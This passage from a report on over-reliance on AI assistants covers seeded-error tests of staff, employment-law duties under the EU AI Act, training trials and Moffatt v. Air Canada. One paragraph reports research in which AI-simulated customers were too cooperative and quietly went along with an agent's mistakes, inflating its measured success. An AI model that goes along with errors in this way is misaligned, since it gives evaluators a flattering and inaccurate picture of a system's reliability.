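$$0.65 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{40}} \approx 0.65 \pm 0.15,$$

or roughly 50% to 80%. If the assistant makes 500 errors a month, staff would miss somewhere between 100 and 250 of them. Narrowing the range to five points either side would take about 350 seeded errors. The formula also treats every catch as independent. If only four people reviewed all 40 drafts, the result would depend heavily on who those four were, and the real range would be wider.

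The test also needs unaltered drafts. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 40 errors, and only their rejection of good drafts would show that they trust the assistant too little.

How realistic the planted errors are matters at least as much as how many there are. A manager who invents a £4,000 refund on a £40 order will learn only that staff notice obvious mistakes. Preference-tuned assistants tend to make more plausible ones, so the best source is probably the wrong drafts from the earlier audit, with names and dates changed. The errors should also be infrequent. Forty in 4,000 drafts would barely change what staff see in a normal week, whereas forty in 200 would put everyone on alert.

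### Fairness to staff and customers

Results like these are much more reliable for a team than for one person. If 20 agents share the 40 errors, each sees two. An agent with a true catch rate of 65% will miss both about 12% of the time ($0.35^2$), so two or three of the 20 would probably score zero through bad luck. The MIT centre also proposes rewarding workers based on such tests, but two errors per person are far too few for that.

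Staff should know that the tests take place, what the company records and who sees the results, but not which drafts are tests. Telling them may make them more careful than usual, which would make the measured catch rate too high. Secrecy is worse, because once people find out, they may assume that the next odd draft is another test, or hide how they use the assistant. The software can reveal each planted error straight after the agent's decision, so that she learns from it.

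A company that has an AI system score its staff from these results may take on extra legal duties. The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for high-risk uses of AI, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says include monitoring or evaluating performance at work. The European Commission's *Employment* page excludes from this category a system that tracks progress in voluntary training and gives feedback only to the employee. National law may go further, because the amended Act lets EU countries keep or introduce rules that protect workers better (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

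Planted errors must not reach customers. When the agent presses send, the software can hold a draft that contains a planted error, show her the mistake and restore the correct version. If it can't do this reliably, the company should use closed tickets in a practice queue, though people may behave differently when they know it is practice. For internal support, the error should go in the displayed answer and never in the policy document, because the assistant could retrieve the false rule for everyone else. For analysis, it is safer to plant errors in an old report than in a live one, because someone could copy a wrong total from a live report into a presentation.

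### Can simulated users replace staff?

Testing staff takes up their time, so an organisation might want to have a language model play the worker instead. Wang and Hu (*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, 2026) checked this approach against an earlier experiment with 50 people. Participants saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to use the full answer or look it up themselves. Across five subject areas, they relied on the AI 83 to 90% of the time when it sounded certain and 6 to 15% when it sounded doubtful.

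The models' reliance rates were often far from people's. Mistral Small, the most accurate of four models in one version of the test, missed the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. When the AI sounded certain about law, for example, people relied on it 83% of the time and Mistral Small 33%. A very small Qwen model always chose to look the answer up, while Phi 3.5 mini relied on most answers even when they sounded doubtful. Prompting Phi to play different kinds of user cut its average error from 37.8 points to 20.0, but made it worse at predicting how reliance differed between subjects.

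These were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the comparison relies on one small human study. A frontier model may do better, but to find out, a company would have to do the staff testing it hoped to avoid.

Studies of simulated customers also cast doubt on using simulated reviewers to test reliance. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with human participants on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly where people pushed back. AI agents therefore succeeded more often with simulators than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing which model played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to nine points. A reliance test mainly measures whether people object to mistakes, so a simulator that rarely objects is a bad substitute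 for a human reviewer. It could still be useful for checking that the software stops seeded drafts from going out.

### Giving the results back to workers

Workers need the results by task, with a description of the errors. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, feedback taught students how often the adviser was right but didn't help them spot its next mistake. The support team in the example might receive something like this:

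- **Delivery replies:** about 2% of drafts are wrong. The team rejected 30 good ones, so a quick read is usually enough.
- **Refund replies:** about 15% are wrong, and most of those use the old refund limit. Compare the amount with the current policy before sending.

The note about the 30 good drafts matters because staff would almost never learn this from the work itself. But if most refund errors do come from an old document, the company should remove the document first, because that would prevent more errors than any amount of feedback.

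An audit describes one version of the assistant, so the company should keep the graded cases and run them again before it installs an update. It should then tell staff which kinds of answer used to be right and are now wrong, even if the assistant gets more answers right overall. A new policy, a new set of instructions or a change to the document search can have the same effect as a new model. If the policy changes, the company also needs to regrade the saved cases.

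It makes sense to test staff soon after the update and again a few months later. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment put in less effort when they had a better algorithm, and a catch rate measured in the first week could miss a similar decline in effort if it happened gradually.

### Does training help?

Courses are the usual remedy for over-reliance, but the trials so far are fairly discouraging. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), some high school seniors read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time. The text did not significantly reduce this, and it made students ignore more of the correct recommendations.

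Telling people to be suspicious of an assistant may not help. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports two experiments in which people classified images with advice from an AI that gradually got worse. Urging them to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to harm it.

More specific prompting advice changed the assistant's responses but did not improve people's performance. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) compared two kinds of training among 60 adults with little chatbot experience, who ranked items for survival scenarios and then discussed their rankings with GPT-4o. Everyone watched a short video about AI and sycophancy. One group then learned general prompting techniques, while the other learned to leave their own assumptions out of the prompt and to ask for criticism and evidence. GPT-4o was much less likely to repeat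 the second group's wrong items at the same rank, with about a quarter of the odds seen in the first group. But it still picked up their wrong items about as often, and participants' final rankings were no more accurate. Everyone received some training, so the experiment can't show whether training is better than none.

There are more hopeful results, though they measure other things:

- *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that lessons for school pupils improved how they regulated their use of a language model in a science task.
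- Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested a short animation and a set of images on 592 Australian adults. Both made people less inclined to ask ChatGPT risky health questions, without putting them off the safer ones. That is the right pattern, but the trial measured intentions and not behaviour.
- Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) ran the one workplace trial here, *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, with 388 employees of a large American retailer. Training that presented AI as a "thought partner" went with higher quality among the best documents. A fixed procedure that made pairs of colleagues use AI together went with lower quality and far fewer documents. The outcome was the quality of the documents, so it isn't known whether either group accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes.

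A company could use seeded errors to test whether its own training course works. It would train a random half of its staff, then compare the two halves' catch rates and the shares of good drafts they rejected. It would need about 140 seeded errors in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 65% to 80%, and more if each person saw several. Few teams are big enough to do this quickly, but a large call centre could.

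### What the law requires

The AI Act's rule on human oversight mentions automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on them. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that this obliges providers to enable awareness of the bias, but the trials of training suggest that awareness may not achieve much.

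According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, employers that use high-risk systems must also give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, keep each system's logs for at least six months, and tell affected workers before using it. These duties do not apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that a 2026 amendment moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

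A broader duty on AI literacy has applied since February 2025. Organisations originally had to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of literacy among staff who use AI. Since the amendment, they only have to take measures that support its development, without having to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. According to the *AI literacy* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, the duty covers chatbots and applies to organisations of every size and sector. It doesn't require certificates or a standard course, but the regulator recommends keeping records, because a lack of literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care if somebody comes to harm.

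The US standards agency NIST published a generative AI profile in 2024. This voluntary guidance lists automation bias and over-reliance among the risks of people working with generative AI.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns what a company owes a customer who believed its chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying his ticket, even if he had already travelled. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him.

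The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The link to the correct policy didn't excuse the airline, because the tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and no employee had reviewed its answer. A company would presumably find it even harder to deny responsibility for a wrong reply that one of its agents had read and sent.

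Most of the office work in the earlier examples falls outside the stricter rules. In its examples, the Commission excludes an assistant that answers new employees' questions about company policy, unless it affects their terms of work or feeds into monitoring or evaluation. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot for general staff questions with a system that ranks job applicants, and advises companies to record why they consider a system high-risk or not. Drafting replies about late parcels or summarising contracts for an analyst would normally fall outside the stricter rules too. The EU's literacy duty still covers these uses, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how often staff accept wrong answers. *Moffatt* was about a customer, so it doesn't help an employee whose assistant understates her parental leave, or a manager who acts on a bad forecast.
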